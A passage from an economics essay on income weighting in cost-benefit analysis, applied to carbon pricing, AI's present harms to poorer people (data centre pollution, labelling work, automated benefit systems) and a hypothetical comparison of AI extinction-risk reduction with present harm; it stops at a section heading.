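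If the cash transfer is a real option, the analyst should compare the project with it. A transfer that delivers 80 cents in the dollar limits the useful weight to 1.25, because any project that needs a higher weight to pass does less for poor people than the transfer would. This is a strong reason to use low weights in a country with a good benefits system, but the argument fails if nobody will send the money. Prest and colleagues note that winners rarely compensate losers in practice. Between countries, transfers large enough to offset climate damage do not exist. The climate panel's 1995 summary on economics accepted that analysts can separate efficiency from fairness only if institutions exist, or can be created, to redistribute the costs. David Bradford, in *On the Uses of Benefit-Cost Reasoning in Choosing Policy Toward Global Climate Change*, argued that simply adding up costs and benefits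 is unlikely to persuade anyone, ethically or politically, when a policy has large effects on distribution and other policies will not make up for them.

### How much weighting raises the price of carbon

Weights make a large difference to the social cost of carbon because most of the damage will happen in countries poorer than the United States. According to Prest and colleagues, the median American income is above the 90th percentile of world income, so if that income is the reference, more than nine in ten people get a weight above 1.

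| Estimate | What it measures | η | Effect of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthoff and colleagues, no time preference | Damage from one more tonne, in American dollars | 1 | 10 to 15 times higher |
| Prest and colleagues | The same | 1 | About 4 times higher |
| Prest and colleagues | The same | 1.4 | Nearly 8 times higher |
| Prest and colleagues | The same | 2 | More than 25 times higher |
| Lang, time preference of 1.5% | Best worldwide carbon price | 1.5 | 15% higher |

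The two estimates at η = 1 differ partly because they use different climate models. In the older model, warming benefits some regions, and without weighting, the gains in rich regions offset much of the loss in poor ones. Weighting shrinks the gains relative to the losses, but it can also magnify gains. When Anthoff and colleagues used a time preference of 3 percent, which emphasises the near future, the unweighted model showed a small net benefit from emissions in all five scenarios. Weighting increased that benefit in three scenarios, reduced it in one and turned it into net damage in the other.

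Prest and colleagues isolated the effect of weighting by using the same η for discounting with and without the weights. With η at 1.4, the weighted cost is more than $1,300 per tonne of carbon dioxide if ρ is 0.1 percent and $400 if ρ is 1.5 percent. The EPA's unweighted estimate was $190. Prest and colleagues weighted whole countries, and weighting by income within each country would probably raise the figures further. Similarly, one estimate by Anthoff and colleagues rose by 31 percent when they replaced 16 large regions with individual countries.

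A higher η can lower the carbon price, because it also increases the discount on damage to richer future generations. In a scenario with rapid growth, Anthoff and colleagues found that raising η from 0.5 to 1.2 cut the weighted cost from about $202 to $51 per tonne. Prest and colleagues found that the weighted cost falls and then climbs as η rises from zero.

Lang's 15 percent and the eightfold increase measure different things. Prest and colleagues weight the damage and compare it with costs that Americans pay. Lang looks for the best single worldwide carbon price, which poor people also pay, so the weights increase the costs as well as the benefits. Suppose people on $7,000 bear $30 of every $100 in both costs and damage, and people on $50,000 bear the rest. At η = 1.4, weighting turns both totals into $540, so damage still equals costs. If the poorer group bears $40 of the damage instead,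 the weighted damage is $687, or 27 percent more than the weighted costs. Weights therefore matter most when one group pays and a poorer one benefits, and this applies to a rule on AI as much as to a carbon tax.

When carbon prices can differ between regions, the best policy in Lang's model changes much more. The 2025 price is $338 per tonne in the United States, $199 in the European Union, $32 in China and $5 in Africa, compared with $25 everywhere under Negishi weights. Global emissions fall by 21 percent, because the extra cuts in rich and middle-income regions outweigh the increases in the poorest ones. Such large price gaps would cause leakage unless countries also taxed the carbon in imports or agreed to binding limits on emissions.

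These results come from one model, and the 15 percent depends heavily on Africa, which suffers the largest damage in the model relative to its economy and has the fastest population growth. Lang found that when Africa is left out of the utility total, the best uniform price is almost the same as under Negishi weights. Lang also shows theoretically that weighting could lower the best price if poor countries suffered less damage or paid more of the cost. Earlier estimates that simply multiplied damage by income weights could not have shown this.

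### What governments have done

Germany's environment agency weights damage relative to German incomes when it calculates its official social cost of carbon. A British government estimate from 2002 also used equity weights. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, allows weights for projects in general. The 2022 edition suggests an η of 1.3, so a pound for someone on half the median income counts as about £2.50. The Green Book's discount rate uses an η of 1. The Treasury therefore already uses different values of η for weighting and discounting, two of the purposes for which the standard model uses a single value.

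When the White House budget office revised its guidance, Circular A-4, in November 2023, the United States had never used such weights in official cost-benefit analysis. The new version set the discount rate at 2 percent and allowed weights based on each affected group's median income relative to the American median. It suggested an η of 1.4, based on a review of evidence on choices about risk, timing and other matters. Agencies that chose to use weights had to apply them to all costs and benefits, and could treat the weighted result as the main analysis or as a check on the unweighted one.

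For a rule that affects only Americans, the weights would often have made little difference, since half the population would get a weight above 1 and half below. For a rule on greenhouse gases, they could have multiplied the benefits by eight, a much larger effect than that of the new discount rate, as Prest and colleagues point out. The circular gave agencies almost no guidance on when to use the weights. The Trump administration revoked the revision in 2025 and restored the 2003 version, which calls for agencies to describe who gains and who loses but provides no weights.

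People who think a government owes more to its own citizens will object to the eightfold increase in particular. At η = 1.4, an American agency would count a dollar lost by a foreigner with an income of $7,000 as $16, and no American government sets its foreign aid budget on that basis. Anthoff and colleagues suggest inferring how much inequality a society will tolerate from its taxes and aid budgets, and keeping climate policy generally consistent with them, though they add that nobody is obliged to copy an unfair tax code. Aid is also a poor guide to what a country owes people it harms. A factory owner who owes the neighbours no charity still has to pay for poisoning their well, and should not pay less because they are poor. A government that does want to favour citizens could count foreigners' losses at, say, half their weighted value, and state that fraction separately from η so that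 readers can see both choices.

Weighted totals are also harder to understand. A newspaper reader could easily mistake a weighted total of $1,300 per tonne of carbon dioxide for money that people actually lose. An agency can avoid this by publishing the ordinary dollar figures for each income group before the weighted total.

Those figures also help with the objection that nobody can measure η. The $100 million regulation in the example had ordinary benefits of $20 million for people on $50,000 and $10 million for people on $7,000. It passes if the poorer group's weight is at least 8, which is true at any η above about 1.06. Officials then have to decide only whether η is above or below 1.06, which is easier than choosing an exact value. Officials who leave the weights out are still choosing a value, because this amounts to setting η at zero for people alive today, usually in an analysis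 that sets it between 1 and 2 when it discounts the future.

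## Measure AI's present harms and benefits to poorer people

To apply an income weight to a harm, the analyst needs to know who bears it, what those people earn, how much they lose, and how much of the loss would not have happened without AI. Suppose a household on $25,000 a year pays $200 more for electricity than it did a few years ago. If data centres caused half of the increase and AI uses 15 percent of their electricity, AI's share is $15. At η = 1.4, with a reference income of $50,000, the household's weight is 2.6, so the weighted loss is $39. Applying the same weight to the full $200 would give $520.

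Few studies supply all four facts. Research on air pollution comes closest, because economists have spent decades measuring what it does to health.

### Air pollution and electricity bills

Data centres damage people's health mainly through the power stations that supply them. In *Health-Informed Computing*, first released as *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) assigned American data centres a share of each regional grid's emissions in proportion to their electricity use. They used an EPA screening tool to estimate where the pollution went and how much illness and death it caused. They estimated the health cost in 2023 at $6.7 billion, or $47 per American household, including about 430 deaths. If data centres grow quickly, the cost in 2028 would be $20.9 billion, including about 1,260 deaths.

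Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, used records of about 2,800 individual data centres in 2025 and a different pollution model. He estimated $4.6 billion of damage from local air pollution, or $18 per megawatt-hour of electricity, compared with $38 for Han and colleagues. Different assumptions about how much fine particles raise death rates could explain a gap of that size, since assuming a stronger effect adds $6.1 billion to Muller's total. He also estimated $20 billion of climate damage, at $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

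Neither total is the cost of AI, which Muller puts at $3.7 billion a year, assuming that AI uses 15 percent of data centre electricity. He calls this provisional, and the share has probably risen since.

Poorer places do not always suffer most from the air pollution data centres cause. The diesel generators that Virginia's data centres keep for emergencies do the most damage per household in the suburbs of Washington, including Fairfax, Montgomery and Loudoun counties, which are among the richest in the country. But several of the worst-hit counties in Han and colleagues' national estimates are in West Virginia, a poor state whose coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. The cost per household in the worst county is about seven times the national average. The EPA tool gives results only for whole counties, so it cannot show whether the poorer households within them breathe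 worse air.

The generator estimate is also weaker than the rest. Han and colleagues put the damage at $220–300 million a year by assuming that the generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow. In 2023 they emitted about 7 percent, which would lower the estimate by nearly a third. Masley, in *A crash course on US air pollution*, found the number hard to believe and compared it with roughly $1.2 billion a year in local tax revenue from data centres. The comparison is fair for the counties that collect the tax, but much of the pollution reaches people who receive none of the revenue.

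Muller values every life equally, at about $10 million, so the income weights should apply to losses of money, such as higher electricity bills, but not to the deaths he counts.

Data centres raise bills when demand for power grows faster than supply. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, pays power stations in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. PJM serves about 67 million people, so the $9.3 billion comes to about $140 each if customers pay all of it. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity. The same $140 has a weighted cost of about $370 for someone on $25,000 and $53 for someone on $100,000. Nobody has published the billing records for the whole region that are needed to split the $9.3 billion by income.

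### The turbines around Memphis

Researchers have measured one AI site, Colossus 2, in much more detail. This data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI, and runs on gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite readings and found that nitrogen dioxide near the site was about half again as high from April to July 2026 as on the same days in the two previous years. No other increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020 was as unusual. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it spread downwind.

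About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase, two thirds of them in Tennessee. About 76 percent are Black, and 27 percent live below the federal poverty line, compared with 18 percent in the surrounding Tennessee county and 10 percent in the Mississippi county.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Using a newer study of how particles affect adults would raise the estimate to 8.5 deaths. Qiang and colleagues leave out childhood asthma, ozone and the soot that the turbines emit directly, so the true cost is probably higher. Most of the people who die are not neighbours of the site, because the particles form slowly as the wind carries the gas away. Half of the deaths occur more than about 150 km from the turbines. An analyst who combined the $49 million with the poverty rate next to the turbines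 would be mixing data on two different groups of people.

Compared with having no data centre, AI caused all of the damage. Compared with a data centre drawing the same power from the grid, it caused very little, because Qiang and colleagues' main model estimates that the turbines do about as much total damage per unit of electricity as the grid. The turbines emit more nitrogen oxides, but the grid includes coal plants that emit more of other pollutants. Relative to grid power, the main effect of the turbines is to move nitrogen dioxide into a poorer neighbourhood.

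The company could cut the estimated deaths by 88 percent by fitting the rest of its turbines with the catalytic equipment that 14 already have, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Over 30 years, the benefits of fitting it to a new turbine are 1.5 to 1.6 times the cost. But Mississippi's permission lasts about a year for most units, and over one year the ratio is 0.18. If the state counted only deaths in Mississippi, even the 30-year ratio would be below 0.3. Equity weights affect the result less than the time period and whether out-of-state deaths count, and they would not justify the equipment over one or two years. If shareholders with incomes of $100,000 bore the whole cost, it would have a weight of 0.38 at η = 1.4. The two-year ratio would then rise from about a third to about 0.9, so the benefits would still be less than the cost.

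xAI says that its turbines use advanced emission controls and that monitoring shows local air meeting or bettering federal standards, according to SuperTalk, a Mississippi broadcaster. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 km away, outside the affected area, and units without the catalytic equipment emit about 98 percent of the turbines' nitrogen oxides. Those two facts weaken the company's reply, although they do not prove that the air breaks the standard. The company has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and to use a permanent plant with a federal permit instead.

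A lawsuit by the civil rights group NAACP may settle whether the turbines needed permits. xAI argued that they were mobile because they sat on trailers, and that the state regulator had told it they were exempt. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the exemption on 30 October 2026 and let the case proceed. Colossus 1, the company's older site in Memphis, had up to 35 turbines, and the county issued a permit for 15 in July 2025, according to Congressman Pallone's letter to SpaceX (2026).

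Most data centres have no study like this one. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* counts about 4 million people within a mile of 550 permitted American data centres and finds that they are disproportionately people of colour and breathe dirtier air. The air readings include pollution from traffic and factories, so they don't show how much the data centres added.

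### Jobs, and the people who label the data

Estimates of AI's effect on work mostly measure exposure, meaning the share of jobs with tasks that AI could do or help with. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated this share at about 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging ones and 26 percent in low-income countries. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index, which covers only generative AI, gives 34 percent in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. It places 3.3 percent of the world's jobs in its most exposed group.

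Exposure to AI can help or harm a worker. An accountant who finishes the books in half the time is exposed, and so is a call-centre worker whose employer closes the office. To estimate the expected loss, an analyst needs the chance that a worker loses their job because of AI and the income they would lose before finding another. For example, a call-centre worker who earns $7,000 a year and has a 3 percent chance of losing half a year's pay has an expected loss of $105, or about $1,650 after weighting at η = 1.4. The 3 percent is invented, and most countries have no reliable estimate to replace it.

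Good measurements of AI's effects on workers exist in a few rich countries. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford examined American payroll records from ADP. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations held steady. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Two years after chatbots arrived, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1 percent. Both results could be right, because a fall among the youngest workers would barely move an average over all ages. Neither study reveals much about poor people, since exposed workers such as software developers and accountants mostly earn above the median.

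The risk for low-income countries may be that they gain less from AI. A 2024 study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization found that nearly half of the Latin American jobs that AI could make more productive lacked the digital infrastructure to benefit. Workers who miss out on these gains are worse off than they could have been, but records of lost jobs do not include this loss.

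AI development employs some people in poorer countries. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Sama, a contractor in Kenya, paid workers about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs.

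A cost-benefit analysis does not count low pay in itself as a harm. If the workers' next best job paid $1 an hour, the labelling job made them better off financially. An unweighted analysis treats a raise of $1 an hour as neutral, because the company loses what the workers gain. The raise counts as a net gain if the analysis gives more weight to money going to poorer people, because the workers are much poorer than the shareholders.

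Psychological harm to the workers who label data and moderate content is clearly a loss, but nobody knows how common it is. Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed more than 100 of these workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines in 2025 and recorded over 60 cases of serious psychological harm. Equidem did not draw a random sample, so its count shows that the harm is real but can't be used to estimate the total number of workers harmed.

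### Automated decisions about benefits

Courts and inquiries have produced better figures on the harm done when governments wrongly accused people of owing money. Nearly all the people affected had low incomes, and the state kept records of what it took from them.

| System | How it worked | People affected | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Simple rule | About 433,000 | A$112 million, then A$475 million more, besides refunds |
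| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, to 2019 | Machine learning chose cases to check | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | At least €30,000 each |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Simple rules | About 40,000 | $20 million settlement, besides refunds |

Robodebt divided a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job averaged A$500 a fortnight over the year. The system therefore counted A$500 of earnings in each fortnight when the person had no work and had rightly claimed benefits, and the person was told to pay money back. The government issued A$1.76 billion of unlawful debts this way and collected about A$750 million. MiDAS made a similar mistake with quarterly earnings, and it added penalties of four times the supposed debt. When Michigan reviewed 22,427 of MiDAS's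 automatic fraud findings, 93 percent were wrong.

Neither system learned from data, so whether they count as AI depends on the definition. An analyst who includes them should say so, because they would make up most of the total.

The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from earlier cases. It scored applications for the risk of error, and holding a foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials then checked the high-scoring families by hand. Families were ruined afterwards, when the authority applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its entire benefit for the year, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials had also pursued some families through investigations of childcare agencies, without the model. To estimate the model's share of the harm, an analyst would need to know how many of the high-scoring families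 officials would have checked anyway, and no inquiry has established that.

Compensation is only a rough measure of the loss. Excluding refunds, Australia's payments come to a little under A$1,400 for each person pursued, while the Dutch minimum is more than 35 times that. Most of the difference comes from what each government was willing to pay, and the rest from the larger Dutch debts. Refunds return the money but do not compensate for an eviction or a breakdown in the meantime.

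### Count the benefits too

Poorer people also gain from AI, so an analyst who weights only the harms will get the wrong answer. Suppose a system costs people on $7,000 a total of $10 million and brings them $12 million, a net gain of $2 million before weighting. At η = 1.4, weighting both sides gives a gain of about $31 million, while weighting only the harms gives a loss of $145 million.

The best trials in low-income countries concern education and health. In 2024 the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Pupils offered a place by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than those who were not, a large effect for so short a programme. The test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English. The comparison group had no extra lessons,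 so some of the gain might have come from spending more time with a teacher.

In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health gave some of its clinicians an AI assistant that warned them about possible mistakes. Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, reported on 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Reviewers found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant, but their patients did not report recovering significantly more often. Applying the value of a statistical life requires an estimate of deaths avoided, and this study was far too small to provide one.

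The gains from AI may also go to the people who need them least. In an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, access had no effect on revenues or profits. It raised them by about 15 percent for owners who had been doing well and lowered them by about 8 percent for those who had been struggling, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. Weighting the results by income would make the overall effect negative, because the losses fell on the poorer owners.

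The evidence on farmers is mostly about how many of them AI reaches. India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 2025. Forecasts that help farmers decide when to plant could be very valuable, but we can't tell from the number of messages sent how much more farmers harvested.

People without internet access get none of these benefits. According to the International Telecommunication Union, 94 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23 percent in low-income ones. Trials recruit from schools, clinics and phone users, so multiplying their average gain by a whole population would overstate the total benefit.

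Muller estimates that AI does $3.7 billion of damage a year, which is 2.4 percent of the gain if AI adds 0.5 percent to American GDP. But about $3 billion of that damage comes from carbon dioxide, which harms mostly poorer people abroad, and Prest and colleagues found that income weights at η = 1.4 raise such damage almost eightfold. That takes the total to about $25 billion, or 16 percent of the gain. The gain must be weighted too. The damage is then 42 percent of the gain if it all goes to people with incomes of $100,000, and 6 percent if it all goes to people with incomes of $25,000. Muller's conclusion that the damage is small compared with the likely gains still holds in each case, though by a narrower margin. Nobody has measured how the gains are divided.

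### Harms without a price

Climate economists face the same shortage of data in the same places. Tamma Carleton and colleagues, whose work on heat and death rates feeds into the EPA's estimate of $190 a tonne, had mortality records from 40 countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa. They estimated the effect there from how heat affects people elsewhere at various incomes and in various climates. There is less basis for extending research on data centre pollution, which comes overwhelmingly from the United States. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil, warns against applying American results to places with different grids, climates and communities.

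Weighting losses by income magnifies errors in the estimates for poorer people, which are also the least accurate. With η = 1.4 and a reference income of $50,000, a dollar lost by someone on $2,000 a year counts as about $91. An error of $10 in measuring that person's loss therefore changes the total by about $900, while the same error for someone on $100,000 changes it by less than $4.

Nobody has yet put a price on the harm from data-centre noise, even in rich countries. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026), a Brazilian paper, found no study that linked measured noise from a data centre to the health of people living nearby. The case for harm rests on research into other industrial noise with the same low, steady hum. Some of the field measurements are also poor. The paper criticises a Virginia study that compared noise in two neighbourhoods using a phone app and did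 not report when or for how long it recorded.

The health effects of using AI are even harder to price. A chatbot may give sound advice to a mother who lives a day's walk from a doctor, or it may persuade her to stay at home when she needs treatment. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers have established ways to measure exposure to tobacco and air pollution but not to AI. Without such measures, nobody can compare the health of people who rely on AI with that of similar people who do not.

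The harm from discrimination is partly measurable. Researchers can send a hiring system identical applications under different names, compare the rejections, and use the wages of the lost jobs to estimate the financial harm. Nobody has a comparable figure for the insult of being discriminated against, or for the harm to people who stop applying.

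## Compare catastrophe risk with present harm in one account

In principle, cost-benefit analysis can measure a small chance of extinction and a loss someone suffers this year on the same scale. Nobody has the data to do this for real AI policies, so every input in the example below is an assumption. The example is still useful for finding which inputs matter most.

### Two imaginary programmes

Suppose one billion people consume $50,000 a year each and seven billion consume $7,000. Each person's VSL is 180 times their yearly consumption, or $9 million in the richer group and $1.26 million in the poorer one. The richer group can pay for either of two programmes, each costing $100 billion a year for ten years, or $100 a year per person in that group.

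Programme A lowers the chance that AI kills everyone in year ten from 1.0 to 0.9 percent. Programme B prevents AI systems from causing $150 billion a year in losses to people living on $2,000 a year, who are among the poorest of the seven billion.

On average, A saves 1 million lives in the richer group and 7 million in the poorer one, worth $9 trillion and $8.8 trillion in plain dollars. B prevents $1.5 trillion in losses over the ten years.

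With income weights that take the richer group as the reference and η = 1.4, a dollar counts as $15.70 for someone on $7,000 and $90.60 for someone on $2,000. The weighted benefits are 9 + (8.82 × 15.7), or $147 trillion, for A and 1.5 × 90.6, or $136 trillion, for B.

| η | Benefits of A, $ trillion | Benefits of B, $ trillion | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 17.8 | 1.5 | A, by 12 to 1 |
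| 1 | 72 | 37.5 | A, by 1.9 to 1 |
| 1.4 | 147 | 136 | A, by 8 percent |
| 2 | 459 | 938 | B, by 2 to 1 |

Nobody could actually collect the weighted sums, since the whole imaginary world consumes only $99 trillion a year.

### What decides the ranking

B overtakes A at an η of about 1.46, close to the 1.4 that the White House budget office suggested in 2023. At η = 1.4, even a modest discount rate of 2 percent removes A's lead, because all of A's benefit comes in year ten while B's starts in year one. If nobody's income grows, A is then worth $121 trillion and B $122 trillion.

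The size of the cut in risk matters at least as much as η.

| Cut in extinction risk from A's $1 trillion | η at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| 0.25 percentage points | 2.2 |
| 0.1 points | 1.46 |
| 0.05 points | 0.97 |
| 0.01 points | 0.08 |
| 0.008 points | B is ahead even without weights |

The top row uses Shulman and Thornley's price for reducing the risk, and the bottom row uses Jones's. An analyst who accepts Shulman and Thornley's lower price would choose A at almost any η that economists use, and one who accepts Jones's would always choose B. The $150 billion a year used for B is no more certain than these prices. It is about 40 times Muller's estimate of the pollution damage from AI in American data centres.

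Weighting raises the value of preventing both extinction and present harm. A's benefits rise about eightfold between η = 0 and η = 1.4, because seven in eight of the people it saves are in the poorer group. An analyst who weighted only B would compare $136 trillion for B with $17.8 trillion for A and wrongly choose B. B gains more from weighting only because the people it helps are poorer than the average person whom extinction would kill. If B's benefits went to people with incomes of $7,000, A would be ahead at every η.

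A less obvious mistake is to use the American VSL for everyone, which implicitly weights A's benefits at η = 1 and raises them to $72 trillion. If B's losses stay in unweighted dollars, A looks 48 times as valuable as B. The ratio is 12 if the analyst weights neither programme and 1.9 if the analyst weights both at η = 1.

The figures for η = 2 assume that everyone's VSL is 180 times their consumption, but the standard utility formula can't produce that at η = 2. In Jones's version, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, with c measured relative to the richer group. Someone on $7,000 has a c of 0.14, so a year of their life has a utility of −0.14, slightly worse than death. A would then be worth about $7.5 trillion instead of $459 trillion. Setting the constant to suit the poorer group doesn't help much, because a year of a rich person's life would then be worth 49 times their yearly consumption.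 People on $7,000 plainly want to go on living, so either η is lower than 2 or a single utility curve can't serve all the purposes economists use it for.

### Separate the roles of η

Raising η to give poor people more weight also raises the discount rate and gives much more weight to disasters that leave survivors. If a disaster cuts people's consumption to a tenth of today's level, each year at that level counts as a loss of 2.3 times today's yearly consumption when η = 1 and 9 times when η = 2.

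The usual proposal for separating these roles is a formula that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed around 1990. It has one number, R, for aversion to risk, and keeps η for aversion to ups and downs over time. The calculation has two steps. The first replaces next year's uncertain welfare with the certain level, S, that would be just as good:

S = (average of U^(1−R))^(1/(1−R))

where U is next year's welfare in each possible outcome. The second combines S with this year's consumption, c:

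welfare now = ((1−β)c^(1−η) + βS^(1−η))^(1/(1−η))

where β is the weight on the future, which falls as pure time preference rises. If R equals η, the formula ranks policies as the standard one does.

Suppose next year's welfare is equally likely to match that of a steady $50,000 a year or a steady $25,000 a year. This gamble is worth the same as a certain $33,300 a year if R is 2, but only $27,000 if R is 10. In the standard formula, an R of 10 means that η is also 10, so growth of 2 percent a year adds 20 percentage points to the discount rate, and damage a century away counts for almost nothing. Epstein and Zin's formula lets an analyst combine an R of 10 with an η of 1.1, so the same growth adds only 2.2 points.

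The price of carbon depends heavily on whether a model uses one number for both risk aversion and dislike of changes over time, or a separate number for each. *Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) compared the two approaches in one climate model. With a single number, today's carbon price fell to nearly zero as risk aversion rose. With separate numbers, greater risk aversion raised the price, as one would expect of people buying insurance. *Recursive Intergenerational Utility in Global Climate Risk Modeling* reports the same pattern, and also finds that a stronger dislike of changes over time works like a higher discount rate, provided the risk is not too large.

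Economists who separate risk aversion from preferences about timing disagree about how much each matters. *Climate Policy and Growth Uncertainty Dicing with DICE* identifies risk aversion as a major determinant of the best climate policy. Hogan and Wagner (2020), also using DICE, found that preferences about timing matter more, which leads back to the old dispute about discounting.

The utilitarian case for keeping one η still stands. Under Epstein and Zin's formula, someone whose R is higher than their η would pay to hear news early, even if they could do nothing about it. Real people may behave this way, but it is a strange principle for a government to follow.

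Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, point out that economists cannot settle the question by observing behavior alone. Adding up utilities rests on axioms that people often violate, so economists who use the standard formula have already made a moral choice. Kelleher and Wagner think policymakers should treat the results of either approach as relevant but not decisive.

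Applying the formula to AI raises two further difficulties. First, if extinction has a welfare of zero and R is above 1, S is zero whenever there is any chance of extinction. Cutting that chance from 1.0 to 0.9 percent would then not raise S. The analyst therefore has to give extinction a welfare above zero, and that value is arbitrary in the same way as Weitzman's consumption floor. Second, the formula separates risk from time but leaves out inequality between people, which matters most in comparing A with B. An analyst who takes the survey by Atkinson and colleagues seriously needs a third number for inequality.

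To add discounting to the example, suppose everyone's consumption grows 2 percent a year and ρ is zero. With a weighting η of 1.4 and a discounting η of 1, A is worth $147 trillion and B $122 trillion. Raising the discounting η to 2 lowers these values to $121 trillion and $110 trillion, so A is still ahead. But if the discounting η stays at 1 and the weighting η rises from 1.4 to 1.6, B is ahead, by $232 trillion to $214 trillion. So over ten years the ranking depends on the judgment about inequality and hardly at all on the one about time.

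### Would anyone have to choose?

Both programmes cost $1 trillion, and each brings benefits worth more than that at every η in the table. The richer group should therefore pay for both, at a total of 0.4 percent of its consumption. The ranking matters only if the group can fund just one.

The money to reduce catastrophe risk and the money to reduce present harm often come from different places. The owner of a gas turbine would pay to clean its exhaust, and an AI company would pay to test its own models, so cancelling the tests would not free money to clean the exhaust. But both aims need legislators' time and inspectors, which are probably scarcer than money.

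Some measures serve both aims. If companies must report serious incidents and let outsiders test their systems, regulators can learn about faulty benefit decisions and about models that evade control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm existing systems do to society can also make other existential risks worse. It proposes mechanisms without estimating how likely they are, but even a weak link could change the ranking in the example. At η = 1.4, B would match A if it also lowered the chance of extinction by 0.008 percentage points.

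Other measures serve only one aim. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. This helps people who use AI now, but on some views of how a catastrophe would happen, it would do nothing to prevent one.

Where there is a real choice between A and B, the outcome depends on who makes it. Suppose B's $150 billion a year is split equally among one billion people with incomes of $2,000, so that each gains $1,500 over ten years. At their VSL of $360,000, A's 0.1-point cut in risk is worth $360 to each of them. They would choose B, which is worth about four times as much. Someone with an income of $7,000 whom B does not help would choose A, which is worth $1,260 to them.

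### Emissions cuts or development aid

Climate economists have argued about a similar choice since 1992, when Thomas Schelling suggested that economic development might protect poor countries from climate change better than emissions cuts. In an article for Econlib, Schelling imagined rich countries spending $200 billion a year on cutting emissions to benefit developing countries fifty or more years later. He expected the developing countries to ask for the money immediately.

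Malaria was one of Schelling's main examples in *What Makes Greenhouse Sense?* He compared Singapore and Malaysia, which have the same climate and lie a kilometre apart. By 2005 Singapore was rich and had almost no malaria, while Malaysia still had a serious problem with it. Forty years earlier the two had been equally poor.

Anthoff and Tol (2011), in *Schelling's Conjecture on Climate and Development*, tested the idea with FUND, a climate model in which a region's vulnerability changes as it gets richer. They calculated how slightly higher income would change the damage in each of 16 regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, extra income reduced damage for the first few decades, mostly by preventing deaths from diarrhoea and malaria. This effect disappeared by about the middle of the century. As warming increased, farming losses made up more of the damage, and cutting emissions clearly became better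 protection than extra income.

The result depends on the model's assumption that today's poorest regions will grow quickly. If some of them stay poor, development would remain their best protection for longer. Anthoff and Tol also left out unlikely catastrophes, which Weitzman considered the main reason to worry about climate change.

In October 2025, Bill Gates told reporters that he would accept an extra 0.1°C of warming in return for eradicating malaria, according to SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025). The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe objected to treating warming and malaria as separate budgets. Climate change is "the hole in every bucket", she said in Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025), because it worsens poverty, disease and shortages of clean water.

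Some supporters of development aid make a more practical argument. The Center for Global Development compares global aid of about $170 billion a year with the trillions that cutting emissions in developing countries will cost over a decade. The aid that goes to low-income countries would add very little to the funding for emissions cuts, but spending it on development could make a real difference to those countries, whose economies total $458 billion. Glennerster and Jayachandran discuss paying for emissions cuts in poorer countries and warn against also counting those payments as development aid.

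Schelling's argument carries over to AI only in part. It depends largely on the beneficiaries of emissions cuts being richer than today's poor. If incomes in a poor country grow 4 percent a year, they will be seven times higher in fifty years, and at η = 1.4 a dollar will do about a sixteenth as much good as it does now. But an AI catastrophe in year ten would kill mostly people alive now, including those on $2,000. Development, which helps protect people from malaria, would also not protect them from an event that kills everyone.

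In another way, Schelling's argument is stronger for AI, because it is much less certain how spending would affect AI risk than how emissions cuts would affect warming. Someone with an income of $2,000 could reasonably give that uncertainty as a reason for preferring help now.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

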